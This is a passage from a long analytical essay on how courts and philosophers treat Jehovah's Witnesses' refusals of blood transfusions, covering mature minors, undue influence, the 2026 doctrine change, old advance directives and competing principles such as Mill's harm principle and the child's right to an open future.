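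As 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors)* (2021) explains, the appeal judges refused to adopt that presumption. A court must balance "the preservation of life and personal autonomy" and follow its own assessment of what is best for the patient. The judges distinguished two meanings of risk, the probability of an event and its consequences. In these cases the probability was tiny, but the consequence was death. They also doubted that doctors could use their emergency powers to give blood to a competent patient who had foreseen the need for it and refused, so hospitals have good reason to go to court before an operation.

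Cobb applied the same law in April 2024 and let the patient refuse. J, an apprentice electrician aged 17 years and 7 months, needed keyhole surgery to clear a blockage near his left kidney. His surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and could not remember transfusing anyone. J said he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he woke to find he had received blood. Cobb called the decision extremely finely balanced. He noted that in six months no court could interfere, and concluded that respecting J's refusal was in his best interests. The operation went well.

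| Patient | Age | Danger without blood | Judge's view of the patient's understanding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (England, 1990) | 15 | Strong risk of death | Not enough | Blood ordered |
| E.G. (Illinois, 1987) | 17 | Death expected within a month | Mature, but no formal finding | Blood ordered |
| AS (Western Australia, 2004) | 15 | Chemotherapy could be fatal | Competent | Blood authorized |
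| A.C. (Manitoba, 2006) | 14 | Serious, perhaps fatal | Assumed to be enough | Blood ordered |
| X (Sydney, 2013) | 17 | High risk of death | Mature | Blood authorized |
| E (England, 2021) | 16 | Hemorrhage very unlikely | Competent | Blood authorized if needed |
| F (England, 2021) | 17 | Severe bleeding possible | Competent | Blood authorized if needed |
| J (England, 2024) | 17 | Severe bleeding very unlikely | Competent | Refusal upheld |

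Age can't explain why J won and F lost, since they were born about a month apart. The low probability of bleeding helps J's case less than it seems to. Blood could save his life only if he bled, but the doctors would also have forced it on him only if he bled, so a low probability reduces both the benefit and the violation. By making the order, the court would have told a competent young man that his decision didn't count, whether or not he bled. That is a reason to let J refuse, and it applies equally to the girl with appendicitis.

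### Age rules in Japan

To make the answer more predictable, a joint committee of Japanese medical societies issued guidelines in 2008 that divide patients into three age groups. Patients aged 18 or over may refuse if they have capacity. For children under 15, doctors try to avoid transfusion but give it if the child's life depends on it, even if both parents refuse. If the parents obstruct treatment, the hospital reports them to the child welfare authorities, who can ask a court to suspend their parental authority. In 2022 the health ministry added that parents who deny a child a medically necessary transfusion for religious reasons are committing neglect.

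For capable patients aged 15 to 17, the result depends on whether they and their parents agree. If the patient wants blood and the parents don't, the patient's consent is enough. If the parents want it and the patient doesn't, doctors may transfuse as a last resort with the parents' consent. If both refuse, doctors treat the refusal like an adult's. E, AS and X would all have had a strong claim to refuse under these rules. But a parent's agreement is a poor safeguard in a Witness family, because the parents usually share the belief that led the teenager to refuse.

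### Rulings in 2026

Courts have continued to give different answers this year. The Irish judge who authorized a transfusion for a pregnant 16-year-old Witness put her survival ahead of her objection. In July, an Irish court found that a girl with stage 4 vaginal cancer who had declined treatment had capacity to decide about her care. The Irish Times' *Teenager who declined cancer treatment has capacity to make decisions* (2026) reports that she understood the side effects and thought they outweighed any likely benefit. Barry Nilsson's *Supreme Court of Victoria authorises a life-saving stem-cell treatment* (2026) describes an Australian case in which the court authorized a stem cell transplant for a 15-year-old with leukemia although she and her mother objected.

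The two Irish cases fit the distinction that the Delaware judges drew in Colin Newmark's case between a transfusion and a harsh treatment that often fails, so they are easier to reconcile than they look.

### The cost of being wrong

The best defense of letting minors consent to treatment but not refuse it is that nobody can measure maturity directly, and a judge who lets an immature girl refuse blood may cause her death. Overriding a mature girl's refusal does her a serious wrong, but she survives and can refuse blood as an adult.

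Suppose a judge thinks that letting an immature girl refuse blood and die is nine times as bad as overriding a mature girl's refusal, and that this girl is 80 percent likely to be mature. Allowing the refusal has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, and ordering the transfusion has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. The judge should therefore order the transfusion, and should let her refuse only when at least 90 percent sure of her maturity. The figure of nine is invented, but any large ratio gives a similar result. If the girl accepts the blood, doubt about her maturity hardly matters, because the judge would have ordered it anyway.

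The best objection is that a patient's understanding does not depend on their answer, since accepting a transfusion and refusing one both require comparing the same two outcomes using the same facts. Tiseo (2023), in *The Law on Minors' Consent and Refusal of Medical Treatment*, criticizes English law for denying even competent minors a final say and proposes reforms.

Research on how teenagers reason gives the objection some support. *Principlism and contemporary ethical considerations for providers of transgender health care* cites a study by Weithorn and Campbell in which 14-year-olds understood and reasoned about treatments roughly as well as 18- and 21-year-olds. *Involvement and Autonomy of Minors in Medical Settings* reports that Hein and colleagues found children older than about 11 may generally be competent to consent to clinical research. But Weithorn and Campbell used hypothetical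 choices, so none of their subjects was deciding whether to die. E.G. was exhausted and incoherent at the time of her first hearing. Teenagers also tend to do worse than adults under emotional pressure, which is a reason to give more weight to directives like those A.C. and J signed months or weeks before treatment.

The argument from fatal mistakes can answer this objection without assuming that a girl who refuses understands less. It only justifies requiring better evidence that she understands. But it works only if the judge has doubts, and the judges who overrode AS, X and F had accepted that all three were mature or competent. If the judge is certain that a girl is mature, the calculation favors letting her refuse.

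Those judges therefore needed another argument, and Basten gave one based on age, that the state should keep minors alive until they are 18. This argument is strongest when the danger will pass, as it would for a girl with appendicitis, who could expect another 60 or 70 years. It is much weaker when the patient will keep needing blood. The 1990 order gave E about two more years, and X would soon be free to refuse. Repeated treatment also makes force harder to justify. In *Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust v LH*, a 2025 English case about chemotherapy, the hospital proposed to bring a young patient in by force and expected to keep him for about 22 weeks.

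### Does the danger decide who is competent?

Another problem with Abella's sliding scale is that doctors estimate how dangerous a refusal is, and the more dangerous they say it is, the more maturity the patient has to show. If she accepts the treatment, nobody is likely to test her maturity at all. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected in the early 1990s that on such a scale a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. A doctor who simply disagreed with her could then override her refusal and say he was protecting someone who couldn't decide.

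An English case from 1998 shows that this danger is real. A 14-year-old Witness with severe burns refused blood, and nobody told her in detail how she would die without it. The judge held that she was not competent, partly because she lacked this information, which the adults around her could have given her. Cobb mentions two more recent cases in which English judges let minors refuse blood, and the doctors did not significantly oppose either refusal.

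Defenders of the scale can answer well by separating how mature a patient must be from how sure the judge must be, as the Illinois judges did by requiring clear and convincing evidence. The judge then looks more carefully when the doctors' forecast is worse, but a girl who is as mature as an adult can still meet the standard. Raising the required level of maturity is harder to defend, because a dangerous choice is not always a complicated one. "You will probably die without blood" is easier to understand than the side effects of four cancer drugs.

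In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a scale of this kind, arguing that a patient's competence should depend on the risks and benefits of the particular choice. Applied consistently, this also means testing a teenager who agrees with her doctors to something dangerous. Courts that test only refusals treat disagreement with the doctor as a sign of immaturity. Kevin Sampson's facial surgery was risky and could safely have waited, so a judge should have examined his consent to it at least as carefully as a refusal.

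Even when applied consistently, the scale measures danger in the doctors' terms. J regarded waking up with another person's blood in his veins as a lifelong harm, and Cobb counted it as one. Most of the other judges treated death as the grave outcome and the transfusion as the safe one. Under that approach, a teenager who thinks the reverse has to meet the highest standard of proof because of the same belief she is asking the court to let her act on.

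## Is the refusal the patient's own decision?

Courts honor an adult's refusal because they take it to be her own decision. Critics reply that the religion's Governing Body has already made the decision for many Witnesses. Until 2026 it decided which blood products a member could take, and a member who knowingly took a forbidden one could lose her family and friends. If the critics are right, a judge who stops a doctor from transfusing such a patient mostly protects the Governing Body's authority over her.

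### Pressure and missing information

Osamu Muramoto has made this criticism since 1998 in a series of articles in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. He is concerned about the minority of Witnesses who privately disagree with the rule, and about others who might disagree if they knew more. He does not claim that the leaders coerce every Witness who refuses blood.

Many members have never heard the case against the rule. Muramoto points to the hundreds of thousands who grew up in Witness families and accepted baptism as minors, with little exposure to critics. *I was pressured into refusing a blood transfusion aged 11* (Kalus, 2026) tells the story of Beatrice Jones, a former Witness who says she was pressured as a child to refuse a potentially life-saving transfusion.

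Members may also learn false things about medicine. In the Jehovah's Witnesses' pamphlet *How Can Blood Save Your Life?*, the leaders appeal to informed consent, saying that once a patient knows the likely results of treatment and of going without, "it is his choice what he will submit to". Louderback-Wood (2005) argued in the *Journal of Church and State* that the same pamphlet misrepresents the medical facts. If she is right, a patient who relied on it has not made the informed choice the leaders describe.

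Fear of being shunned may also influence a patient's refusal. Muramoto cites a 1988 *Watchtower* article in which the leaders compared expulsion to the execution of wrongdoers in ancient Israel. In the same article, a woman called Margaret recalled that being cut off from her loved ones had given her "a strong desire to repent". Muramoto also repeats an elder's account of a man with leukemia who was expelled after a Witness visiting the hospital saw him receiving blood and reported him. About six months later, the man wept and begged the elders to take him back so that he would not die out of God's favor. They did, and he died within weeks. *Are there morally relevant differences between hymen restoration and bloodless treatment* acknowledges that someone who expects to be isolated like this may understandably prefer to go without a life-saving operation.

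Muramoto's best evidence comes from a rule about military service. Until 1995, when they left the matter to individual conscience, the leaders forbade young men to accept civilian work in place of military service. Branch offices in several major countries wrote to the Governing Body that, on the whole, their young men did not understand the reason for this rule but were willing to go to prison for it. Thousands went to prison over about fifty years. Some Witnesses are probably also willing to risk death for a rule they can't explain.

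Donald Ridley, a lawyer for the Watch Tower Society, the Witnesses' main legal body, replied that Muramoto was describing "nonexistent problems". As Muramoto quotes him, Ridley said that people who want to leave readily do so, that expulsion ends spiritual ties but not family ones, and that elders are not appointed to pry into members' private affairs. He added that everyone is subject to outside influences, such as television and newspapers. He also thought that helping members take blood in secret would encourage hypocrisy, since Witnesses believe God sees what they do in private.

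Ridley had a point about obedience. A woman who joins the denomination as an adult, knowing its rule, may follow the leaders because she has decided to trust them to read the Bible correctly. Most patients who accept a transfusion trust their doctors in much the same way, and nobody calls their consent invalid because they can't explain how red cells carry oxygen.

He was less convincing about what members lose by leaving, since many former members say their relatives will not speak to them. In a 1998 settlement with Bulgaria, the Witnesses' representatives promised that members there could accept blood without any control or sanction, but the penalty remained elsewhere. According to *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment*, the denomination stopped taking disciplinary action in 2000 against members who willingly accepted blood. Its leaders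 instead treated those members as having resigned, and other Witnesses shunned them just as before.

In 2010, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether Jehovah's Witnesses were pressured into refusing blood. Russian courts had dissolved the Witnesses' Moscow community, partly for encouraging members to refuse it. The European court found no evidence that anyone had put improper pressure on a patient. It thought the cards that Witnesses carry showed a deliberate choice, made without the rush of an emergency. *Cultural competences among future nurses and midwives* describes the version used in Poland as a ready-made form that a member signs before two witnesses. The cards are weaker evidence than the court thought, because members would sign the same text whether they were convinced or frightened.

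In 1998, Muramoto suggested that doctors meet Witness patients in private, raise questions about the doctrine and then honor whatever the patient decided, including a refusal. A year later, in *Bioethics of the refusal of blood by Jehovah's Witnesses*, he proposed a "don't-ask-don't-tell" policy, under which the denomination would treat members' medical care as private. The denomination has since moved partway toward this. AJWRB's *Jehovah’s Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026) reports that, under current Witness guidance, members have little need to discuss medical decisions with anyone except their appointed health care agents.

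Privacy helps a patient who wants blood but fears others will find out, and it does not harm one who sincerely refuses. A private talk about doctrine is riskier, because a doctor who questions a sick patient's religious beliefs is also putting pressure on her.

### Must the belief be rational?

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer made a different criticism in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997). They argued that doctors inform patients because people need true beliefs about their options in order to direct their own lives. But a patient can have all the facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. So the reason for informing patients is also a reason to help them think clearly.

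Savulescu and Momeyer argued that an irrational choice can still be the patient's own, but not if it rests on an irrational belief. A diabetic who understands what insulin does and refuses it because he finds the injections tedious may be foolish, but he knows what he is choosing. He doesn't know what he is choosing if he refuses because he thinks a neighbor's curse causes his illness. They argued that a Witness's refusal of blood also rests on an irrational belief.

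If doctors could disregard every refusal based on a belief they found irrational, many ordinary religious choices would lose their protection. A Muslim patient who fasts during Ramadan against medical advice and a Catholic patient who refuses an abortion that would make her safer both rely on claims that no doctor can test. In *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (2012), the philosopher Gregory Bock examined the Witnesses' scriptural reasons and rejected the charge that those reasons are irrational. He also questioned whether we should give up the traditional view of informed consent.

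A defender of Savulescu and Momeyer could say that they object to bad reasoning, not religion. In 2005, for example, a Witness could take albumin but not platelets, and the leaders had cited no Bible verse to justify the difference. She could answer that she trusted the people who drew the line. A doctor would then have to judge whether that trust was reasonable, which is no easier than judging the theology.

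Savulescu and Momeyer mostly wanted doctors to help patients deliberate, and a doctor can tell a patient, for example, that bloodless surgery will not replace the platelets she lacks. Requiring patients to hold rational beliefs before their refusals count as valid would go much further, because the doctor whose advice the patient had rejected would usually judge whether her beliefs were rational.

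### How a court tests for undue influence

English law does not require a refusal to be rational. In *Re T* (1992), unrelated to the liver transplant case, John Donaldson wrote that a competent adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are rational, irrational or unknown, or for no reason. He and two other Court of Appeal judges still set T's refusal aside.

T was 20 years old and 34 weeks pregnant when she entered hospital after a car accident. Her mother, a committed Witness, had raised her, but T had never become a member. After spending time alone with her mother, T told a nurse that she did not want blood. When doctors were planning a cesarean, she spoke privately with her mother again and refused a second time. The staff reassured her that women seldom need blood after the operation and that other treatments existed. She signed a refusal form that nobody explained to her.

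The baby was stillborn, and T's condition worsened until she was on a ventilator and could not speak for herself. Her father and boyfriend went to court. Alan Ward, who had ordered blood for the boy E two years earlier, allowed doctors to transfuse her, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

Donaldson accepted that relatives may argue with a patient, even forcefully, as long as she makes the final decision herself. The court must ask whether she means what she says or is only trying to satisfy someone else or get some peace. He told judges to consider the patient's condition, because someone who is tired, in pain or on strong drugs is easier to overpower, and her relationship with the person persuading her. A parent or spouse may have a great deal of power over her, especially when the argument is about religion.

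In T's case, the judges thought that her illness and her mother's influence had undermined her refusal. The staff had also given her false reassurance, and she refused blood believing she was unlikely to need it. Her refusal therefore did not cover a situation in which she might die without it.

The test works well for pressure at the bedside but does little for the patients who worry Muramoto most. Suppose a healthy 45-year-old Witness fills in her blood refusal card at home, partly because she knows that her sisters would stop speaking to her if she ever took blood. Because no relative has worn her down in hospital and she is unlikely to tell a judge about her fear, a court would almost certainly uphold her refusal.

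Judges have a good reason not to look much further back into how a patient came to her beliefs. Nearly everyone's religion owes something to upbringing and to the people they would disappoint by leaving it, so a court that discounted Witnesses' refusals for that reason would find it hard not to discount other religious patients' decisions too. Hospitals can do more than judges here, and more easily, by making sure that someone asks the patient what she wants when no relative or visiting elder is in the room, as T's nurses could have done.

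### What Witnesses choose when someone asks

Researchers have rarely asked individual Witnesses what they would accept. In 1982, Larry Findley and Paul Redstone published a survey of 59 adult Witnesses. Seven (12 percent) were willing to accept some treatment that the doctrine then banned. If the 59 had been a random sample of all Witnesses, the true figure could plausibly be between 6 and 23 percent, but they all came from one congregation and were answering about an imagined emergency. Some of the seven may not have known that the treatment was forbidden, and other members may have hidden their doubts.

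In 2004, Cynthia Gyamfi and Richard Berkowitz reported on the health care proxies of some 60 pregnant Witnesses who had come to give birth at Mount Sinai in New York. Most of the women would accept blood or a blood product of some kind. The doctrine already allowed members to accept many fractions, so this figure doesn't show widespread dissent. About one in ten would accept whole blood, which is stronger evidence of dissent because the leaders banned it then and still do. The women had a real chance of needing blood, so their answers in these documents deserve more weight than replies to a questionnaire. But some of the women the hospital recorded as Witnesses may have been inactive or never baptized.

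Both studies are small and old. In each, about one person in ten departed from the rule, which is enough to make it dangerous for a doctor to assume that a Witness refuses everything. *Ethics in the operating room*, a review of research on surgical ethics, cites several authors who warn that patients do not always state their wishes clearly. The nine in ten who kept to the rule may have agreed with it, trusted the people who made it or feared the penalty, and neither study could separate these motives.

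### Refusals made before the rule changed

Isaac Valdez, a 26-year-old Witness, had an epileptic seizure, fell and hit his head. He carried a card refusing blood, and he confirmed the refusal when he briefly regained consciousness in hospital. A neurosurgeon later told his family that only an emergency operation with a transfusion could save him. They followed his wishes, and he died on August 26, 2026. Twenty-three days later, the Governing Body left the decision whether to accept the main blood components to each member's conscience.

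News Made Clear's *Brother calls for apology after Jehovah's Witnesses change blood transfusion rules* (2026), which summarizes a BBC News report, says that Isaac's twin brother Jacob, a former Witness, believes Isaac might still be alive if the leaders had acted sooner. Jacob wants them to apologize. Nobody can know whether he is right. The BBC did not report which blood product the surgeons needed, and Isaac might have refused it even under the new rule, or died during the operation anyway.

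The March change raises the same question about planned surgery. AJWRB tells of a Witness elder whose transplant was scheduled months ahead, when the rule still forbade him to store his own blood. He bled internally after the operation and died on the third day. Stored blood might not have saved him, but the leaders had ruled out an option that they later allowed.

The reversals show that some refusals depended on a rule the Governing Body could change, but not which patients would have chosen differently. Patients who carried the same card could have had different reasons for refusing. One might have concluded from her own reading of Acts that God forbids red cells, and would have refused them whatever the leaders taught. Another might have relied on the Governing Body's interpretation, and so sincerely refused before a rule change and sincerely accepted after it. A third might have wanted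 blood all along but feared losing her family.

Later figures will not fully settle whether refusal was the patient's own decision. Suppose a hospital finds in 2028 that half of its Witness patients accept red cells. The old rule must then have affected many people's choices, but the leaders removed the religious prohibition and the threat of shunning at the same time, so the hospital couldn't tell which had mattered. Patients who accept red cells, plasma and platelets but refuse whole blood would be more revealing. Taking all three components differs little medically from taking whole blood, so these patients would probably be following the Governing Body's line, which would be good evidence of deference but not of coercion.

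Even AJWRB, which campaigned against the old policy, accepts that the reversals do not prove that every earlier refusal was uninformed. A decision can be a patient's own even if the advice she relied on was later withdrawn. Many patients in the 1980s agreed to transfusions that doctors would no longer recommend, but their consent was still valid.

A patient may refuse red cells because she thinks her religion still forbids them to every member. Her doctor can tell her about the September announcement without arguing over Acts 15, because what the Governing Body now permits is a matter of fact. If she still refuses, the doctor has much better reason to believe that the decision is hers.

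### Directives signed under the old rule

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient whether the refusal is their own decision. According to AJWRB, the Witnesses have announced a new medical directive and told members that in the meantime they may use other legally recognized documents or ask hospitals to record their wishes. So a Witness who now wants red cells may still be carrying an old form that refuses them.

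English law has a rule that fits this problem fairly well. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient did not anticipate the present circumstances and that they would have affected her decision. Few Witnesses who signed a form in 2019 can have expected their leaders to permit red cells. It is harder to decide whether the change would have affected this particular patient's decision.

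The 2003 English case *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* concerned a young woman from a Muslim family who had become a Witness with her mother and signed a directive refusing blood. She later became engaged to a Muslim man, promised to return to Islam and stopped attending Witness meetings. When she fell dangerously ill, her father asked the court to let doctors transfuse her. The judge, James Munby, held that the directive had rested entirely on a faith she had since abandoned, so it was no longer binding. He also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to rely on the refusal.

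The woman in Munby's case had given up the religion, but a Witness with a 2019 directive may be as devout as ever even though her leaders have dropped the rule. Her directive should lapse if she refused red cells only because her leaders required it, but not if she had reached the same view herself. The directive's wording may help show which is true, since a form in which she explains her own reasons is better evidence than a printed text. Anything she told her relatives after September 2026 may also help. AJWRB warns that a health care agent should report the patient's values and not substitute his own, which matters when the agent belongs to the same congregation.

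Her silence also becomes more significant with time. Doctors could infer almost nothing from her failure to replace her card if she lost consciousness the day after the announcement, but they could infer a lot if she had discussed the new rule with her family and kept the old card for two years. If real doubt remained after reasonable inquiries, the European Court's approach in *Pindo Mulla* would favor treating her. An Ontario doctor would probably need some evidence about the patient herself, beyond the news about her denomination. A Witness who still refuses red cells can avoid this uncertainty by signing and dating a new form that names them.

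## What principle separates deciding for oneself from deciding for a child?

Anyone who thinks the Illinois Supreme Court was right to protect Bernice Brooks's refusal of blood needs a principle other than the simplest one, that whoever has the better judgment decides. That rule would let doctors transfuse a dying infant against her parents' wishes, but it would also have let them transfuse Brooks, because her doctor understood her ulcer better than she did.

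Adults often judge their own good better than others do, and a defender of the rule might answer that Brooks did, even though her doctor knew more about her chances of survival. But the right to refuse doesn't depend on this. Judges uphold refusals they consider foolish without first checking whether the patient knows what is good for her.

### Starting from the adult

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own physical or moral good. If an act affects nobody else, or only people who agree to be affected, the person should be free to do it and take the consequences, provided that everyone concerned is an adult of ordinary understanding.

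In *On Liberty*, Mill tested this with the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, only he can judge whether crossing is worth the danger. Others should warn him and then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. A doctor who transfuses an unconscious stranger is like the passer-by. But if the patient is a competent Witness, Mill allows the doctor only to warn her. Even if she is certain to die without blood, forcing it on her would not give her what she wants, because she would rather die than accept it.

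Mill limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and left out anyone below the legal age of adulthood. He thought people who still need others to look after them must be protected from their own actions as well as from injury by others. Parents who refuse blood for a baby can't appeal to his principle anyway, because they are putting someone else at risk. Later in *On Liberty*, Mill complained that people talk as if a man's children were literally part of him.

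Mill's exclusion of children has two weaknesses. First, maturity and legal age are different tests, and they give different answers for a 17-year-old who understands her illness as well as any adult. Second, the principle gives little protection if the person who wants to take over a decision also decides who is mature. Mill, who spent most of his career at the East India Company, also excluded whole societies he considered backward, and he thought a ruler intent on improving them could use any means that worked.

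Courts have relied more on the right to control one's own body. In 1891, the US Supreme Court refused to make Clara Botsford, who was suing a railway over an injury, undergo a surgical examination that the company wanted. The judges wrote that no common-law right is more carefully guarded than each individual's "possession and control of his own person". This right explains why Witness parents can refuse blood for themselves but not for their baby, since the blood would go into the baby's body. It also explains why the state may make a father pay for his children's food but may not make him accept a transfusion so that he can keep earning.

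An infant can't exercise control over her own body. The pediatrician Douglas Diekema explains that under American law, an incompetent patient keeps the right to that control, and someone else must exercise it for her. If the patient was once competent, the person deciding for her tries to make the choice she would have made, based on what she said or wrote. An infant has never had a view about medicine, so whoever decides for her has to protect her welfare instead. Doctors have to treat an unconscious stranger in much the same way as the infant if nobody can find out what his views were.

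Another possible principle is that any patient with capacity makes her own decision. This works well for adults and for the 17-year-old, because it depends on the patient's understanding rather than her age. But it doesn't help in choosing between the parents, the doctor and a judge when the patient lacks capacity.

### Starting from the child

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay that every child has a right to an open future. Joseph Millum sets out the argument in detail in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014). Adults and children share some moral rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, but only autonomous adults have others, such as the right to practice a religion. Children have rights to the care they depend on and what Feinberg called rights-in-trust, which are adult freedoms that other people must save for the child until she can use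 them.

Feinberg gave the example of a two-month-old baby, who can't yet walk. Someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate in advance her right to walk down a street. Refusing a transfusion for a dying infant goes further, because death takes away every freedom she would have had as an adult, including the freedom to become a Witness.

Millum agrees that parents owe their children a good deal, but he thinks Feinberg failed to show that they owe an open future. Feinberg's example of cutting off a baby's legs doesn't show that parents must preserve particular options, Millum argues, because it involves destroying a capacity, and because it is an assault that would be wrong even if the baby could never have walked. Feinberg also argued more generally that nobody may make certain choices for a child now because they will be hers to make once she is autonomous. Millum replies that respecting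 autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides at the time, and a baby can't yet make autonomous decisions. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow.

Feinberg also didn't specify how open the future has to be. He sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. Taken literally, this would mean that a mother wrongs her son if she moves to another city for a better job and his new school has no music lessons. A father would wrong his daughter by turning down a free baptism from a sect that admits only people baptized as infants. Most philosophers who use the idea require only a reasonable range of options. That avoids these absurd results, but Millum points out that they then need some other principle to determine which options matter.

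These objections matter little when a child is dying. Millum describes a minimal version of the right that protects only the child's ability to grow into an autonomous adult, and even this version rules out letting her die. The objections matter more for someone like Ricky Green, the Pennsylvania teenager who needed spinal surgery but was not in danger of dying. A right to maximum opportunity would support the operation, but it would also support many other intrusions into family life. A right to a reasonable range of options might or might not require giving him the chance to stand, if the surgery is risky and may fail.

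Lainie Friedman Ross, an American pediatrician and philosopher, focuses on the limits of parents' authority in her theory of constrained parental autonomy. As Diekema summarizes it, parents may put the family's interests ahead of what is best for one child as long as they meet every child's basic needs. They may not abuse, neglect or exploit a child, and they must provide the goods, skills, liberties and opportunities the child needs to become an adult who can make and carry out her own plans.

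This makes parents something like trustees, who have limited powers over property they manage for someone else. Ross gives parents more freedom than an ordinary trustee, who may not spend one beneficiary's money on the rest of the family. Without that freedom, family life would be impossible. Diekema gives the example of taking his children along in the car when he goes to get his morning coffee. The drive exposes them to a small risk and does them no good, but hardly anyone would say he had to stay at home.

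The usual reasons for letting parents decide also suggest where their power should end. Parents tend to know their children best, want what is good for them, and be well placed to settle conflicts within the family. They also have an interest in passing on their values, and families need some privacy to flourish. These are good reasons to let parents make many mediocre decisions, but they give much weaker support to a decision that will kill the child. Ross would have the state intervene when a refusal threatens the child's life or puts her at high risk of serious illness, if the treatment is proven and very likely to succeed. That fits both the order for Baby AB in Dublin and the Delaware ruling that let Colin Newmark's parents refuse chemotherapy.

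Matthew Clayton, a political philosopher at the University of Warwick, would restrict parents much more. Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, starts from the view, held by many liberals, that the state should govern by principles all its people can accept, whatever their religion, because they don't choose the state they are born into and it can force them to obey. On this view, the state should not steer people away from Christianity even if officials knew that a Christian life was always worse for them. Clayton argues that parents are in a similar position, because children don't choose their families and parents both coerce them and shape their values.

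The obvious objection is that a baby has no convictions for her parents to violate, but Clayton replies that she will have some later. Her parents know that she may look back as an adult and reject the religion they enrolled her in, and they could have raised her well without enrolling her. He concludes that they have a strong reason not to baptize her or encourage her to pray. He thinks atheists are equally wrong to raise a young child to reject religion. In *Independence for Children*, Clayton (2025) defends the same approach at book length and adds that children become entitled to follow their own religious views as they develop.

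On this account, parents who refuse blood because of Acts 15 are imposing a contested doctrine on someone who has not accepted it. But a girl transfused under a court order may also object later, if she grows up to be a devout Witness. Clayton's principle can distinguish the two cases because it concerns what adults are trying to do. He argues that parents who let a small daughter dance do not wrong her, even if they foresee that she may one day consider dancing ungodly, because they are not trying to win her over to any view of dancing. A doctor who gives a baby red cells to keep her alive is not trying to convert her either.

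Anyone who uses Clayton's theory to justify a transfusion also has to accept that infant baptism and much of ordinary religious upbringing are wrong. His ban on imposing a doctrine also doesn't cover every harmful refusal. The New Zealand parents who would accept blood only from unvaccinated donors had a medical objection rather than a religious one. Clayton could still criticize them, because he also requires parents to give a child the physical and mental abilities she needs to lead her own life. That requirement is very close to Ross's idea of basic needs, and it could justify the transfusion without the rest of Clayton's theory.

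### Six cases

The table compares each principle with the answer that seems right in six cases. Two of those answers are disputable. Courts disagree about 17-year-olds, and the table assumes that the 17-year-old in its example has clearly shown that she understands her decision and means it. For a child who is not in danger of dying, the table assumes that the parents decide unless their choice risks serious harm to the child that a safe treatment would prevent. Diekema describes a child with cancer whose parents refuse painkillers because they fear the drugs will kill him. Their refusal does not endanger his life, but it leaves him in agony, so the state should make sure he gets the drugs. Parents in a well-vaccinated town may usually refuse routine vaccines. If their child has a deep, dirty wound, the state may order a tetanus shot, but it may not add the chickenpox vaccine during the same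 visit.

| | Competent adult | Dying infant | 17-year-old who understands | Adult with young children | Child not in danger of dying | Unconscious adult, wishes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer that seems right** | May refuse | Transfuse | May refuse | May refuse if someone will care for the children | Parents decide, short of serious harm | Transfuse |
| Better judgment prevails | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
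| Mill's harm principle | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Unclear | Right |
| Control of one's body | Right | No answer | Right | Right | No answer | No answer |
| Capacity | Right | No answer | Right | Right | No answer | No answer |
| Open future, taken literally | Right | Right | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong | No answer |
| Constrained parental autonomy | No answer | Right | Unclear | Right | Right | No answer |
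| No imposed doctrine | Right | Right if the refusal is religious | Right | Unclear | Unclear | No answer |

The rule that better judgment should prevail gives the wrong answer in four cases. In one, it would let experts overrule parents whenever the experts could make a better choice, even about a minor operation. The rule works only for the infant and the unconscious stranger, who have made no decision to override.

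Mill's principle does not settle the case of the 17-year-old, because Mill left the age of adulthood to the law. It is more useful for the adult who has young children. Mill wrote that a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family may deserve punishment, but for failing his family, not for the extravagance. A court following Mill would ask whether anyone will look after the children, as the Florida judges did in Norma Wons's case. The principle is less useful in Ricky Green's case. Refusing the surgery might harm him, but Mill held only that harm to others gives society a reason to consider stepping in, not that it always should.

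If children had a literal right to as many opportunities as possible, the state could have forced Wons to accept blood, because her children would have had more opportunities with a living mother. That result would be wrong, and Feinberg would probably have rejected it, since he plainly believed in adult autonomy. But to avoid it, he would have needed to limit what children can demand.

Clayton's view of such a parent is harder to work out. He holds that people have a claim to independence only if they meet their duties to others reasonably well. In his view, someone may shove a man into a pond if that is the only way to save a drowning child and the burden on the man is small, even if the man denies having any duty to help. A transfusion might look like a similarly small burden on a mother whose children need her, but by her own account it would be a great one. Clayton's principle is also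 unclear about a child who is not in danger, because it treats the parents' religious reason as illegitimate but sets no threshold of harm for involving a court.

No single principle gets all six cases right, but a combination does fairly well. People who have capacity control their own bodies. Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must follow any known wishes of that person, and otherwise protect her basic needs. Under this combination, a Witness mother who refuses blood for herself is exercising her own right. When she refuses it for her baby, she is using a power that she holds largely for the baby's sake, and a court can ask whether she is using it well. The doctors' better judgment matters a great deal to the court's answer, because the judge needs to know what will happen to the baby without blood.

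The combination leaves open the hard questions of how sure a court must be that a teenager is mature and how much harm counts as serious. It also relies on the court being able to tell what harms a child, which Witness parents may deny.

### What if the parents are right?

A 1961 pamphlet by the Witnesses' leaders warned parents that if they broke God's law on blood to save a child and the child died anyway, they would have endangered the child's chance of everlasting life. A mother who believes this could see a transfusion as a worse harm than death. She agrees with the judge that adults must protect children from serious harm, and she thinks refusing the transfusion does that.

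Diekema grants that the loss of salvation is not a trivial consequence. But when he applies his own conditions, he writes that a transfusion carries minimal risk, which is true only if the mother is wrong that blood endangers her child's salvation. If eternal life is infinitely valuable, a judge who saw even a one-in-a-thousand chance that blood would deprive a baby of it would have to conclude that the risk outweighs a whole lifetime on earth. So a judge who orders the transfusion is in effect giving the mother's fear no weight.

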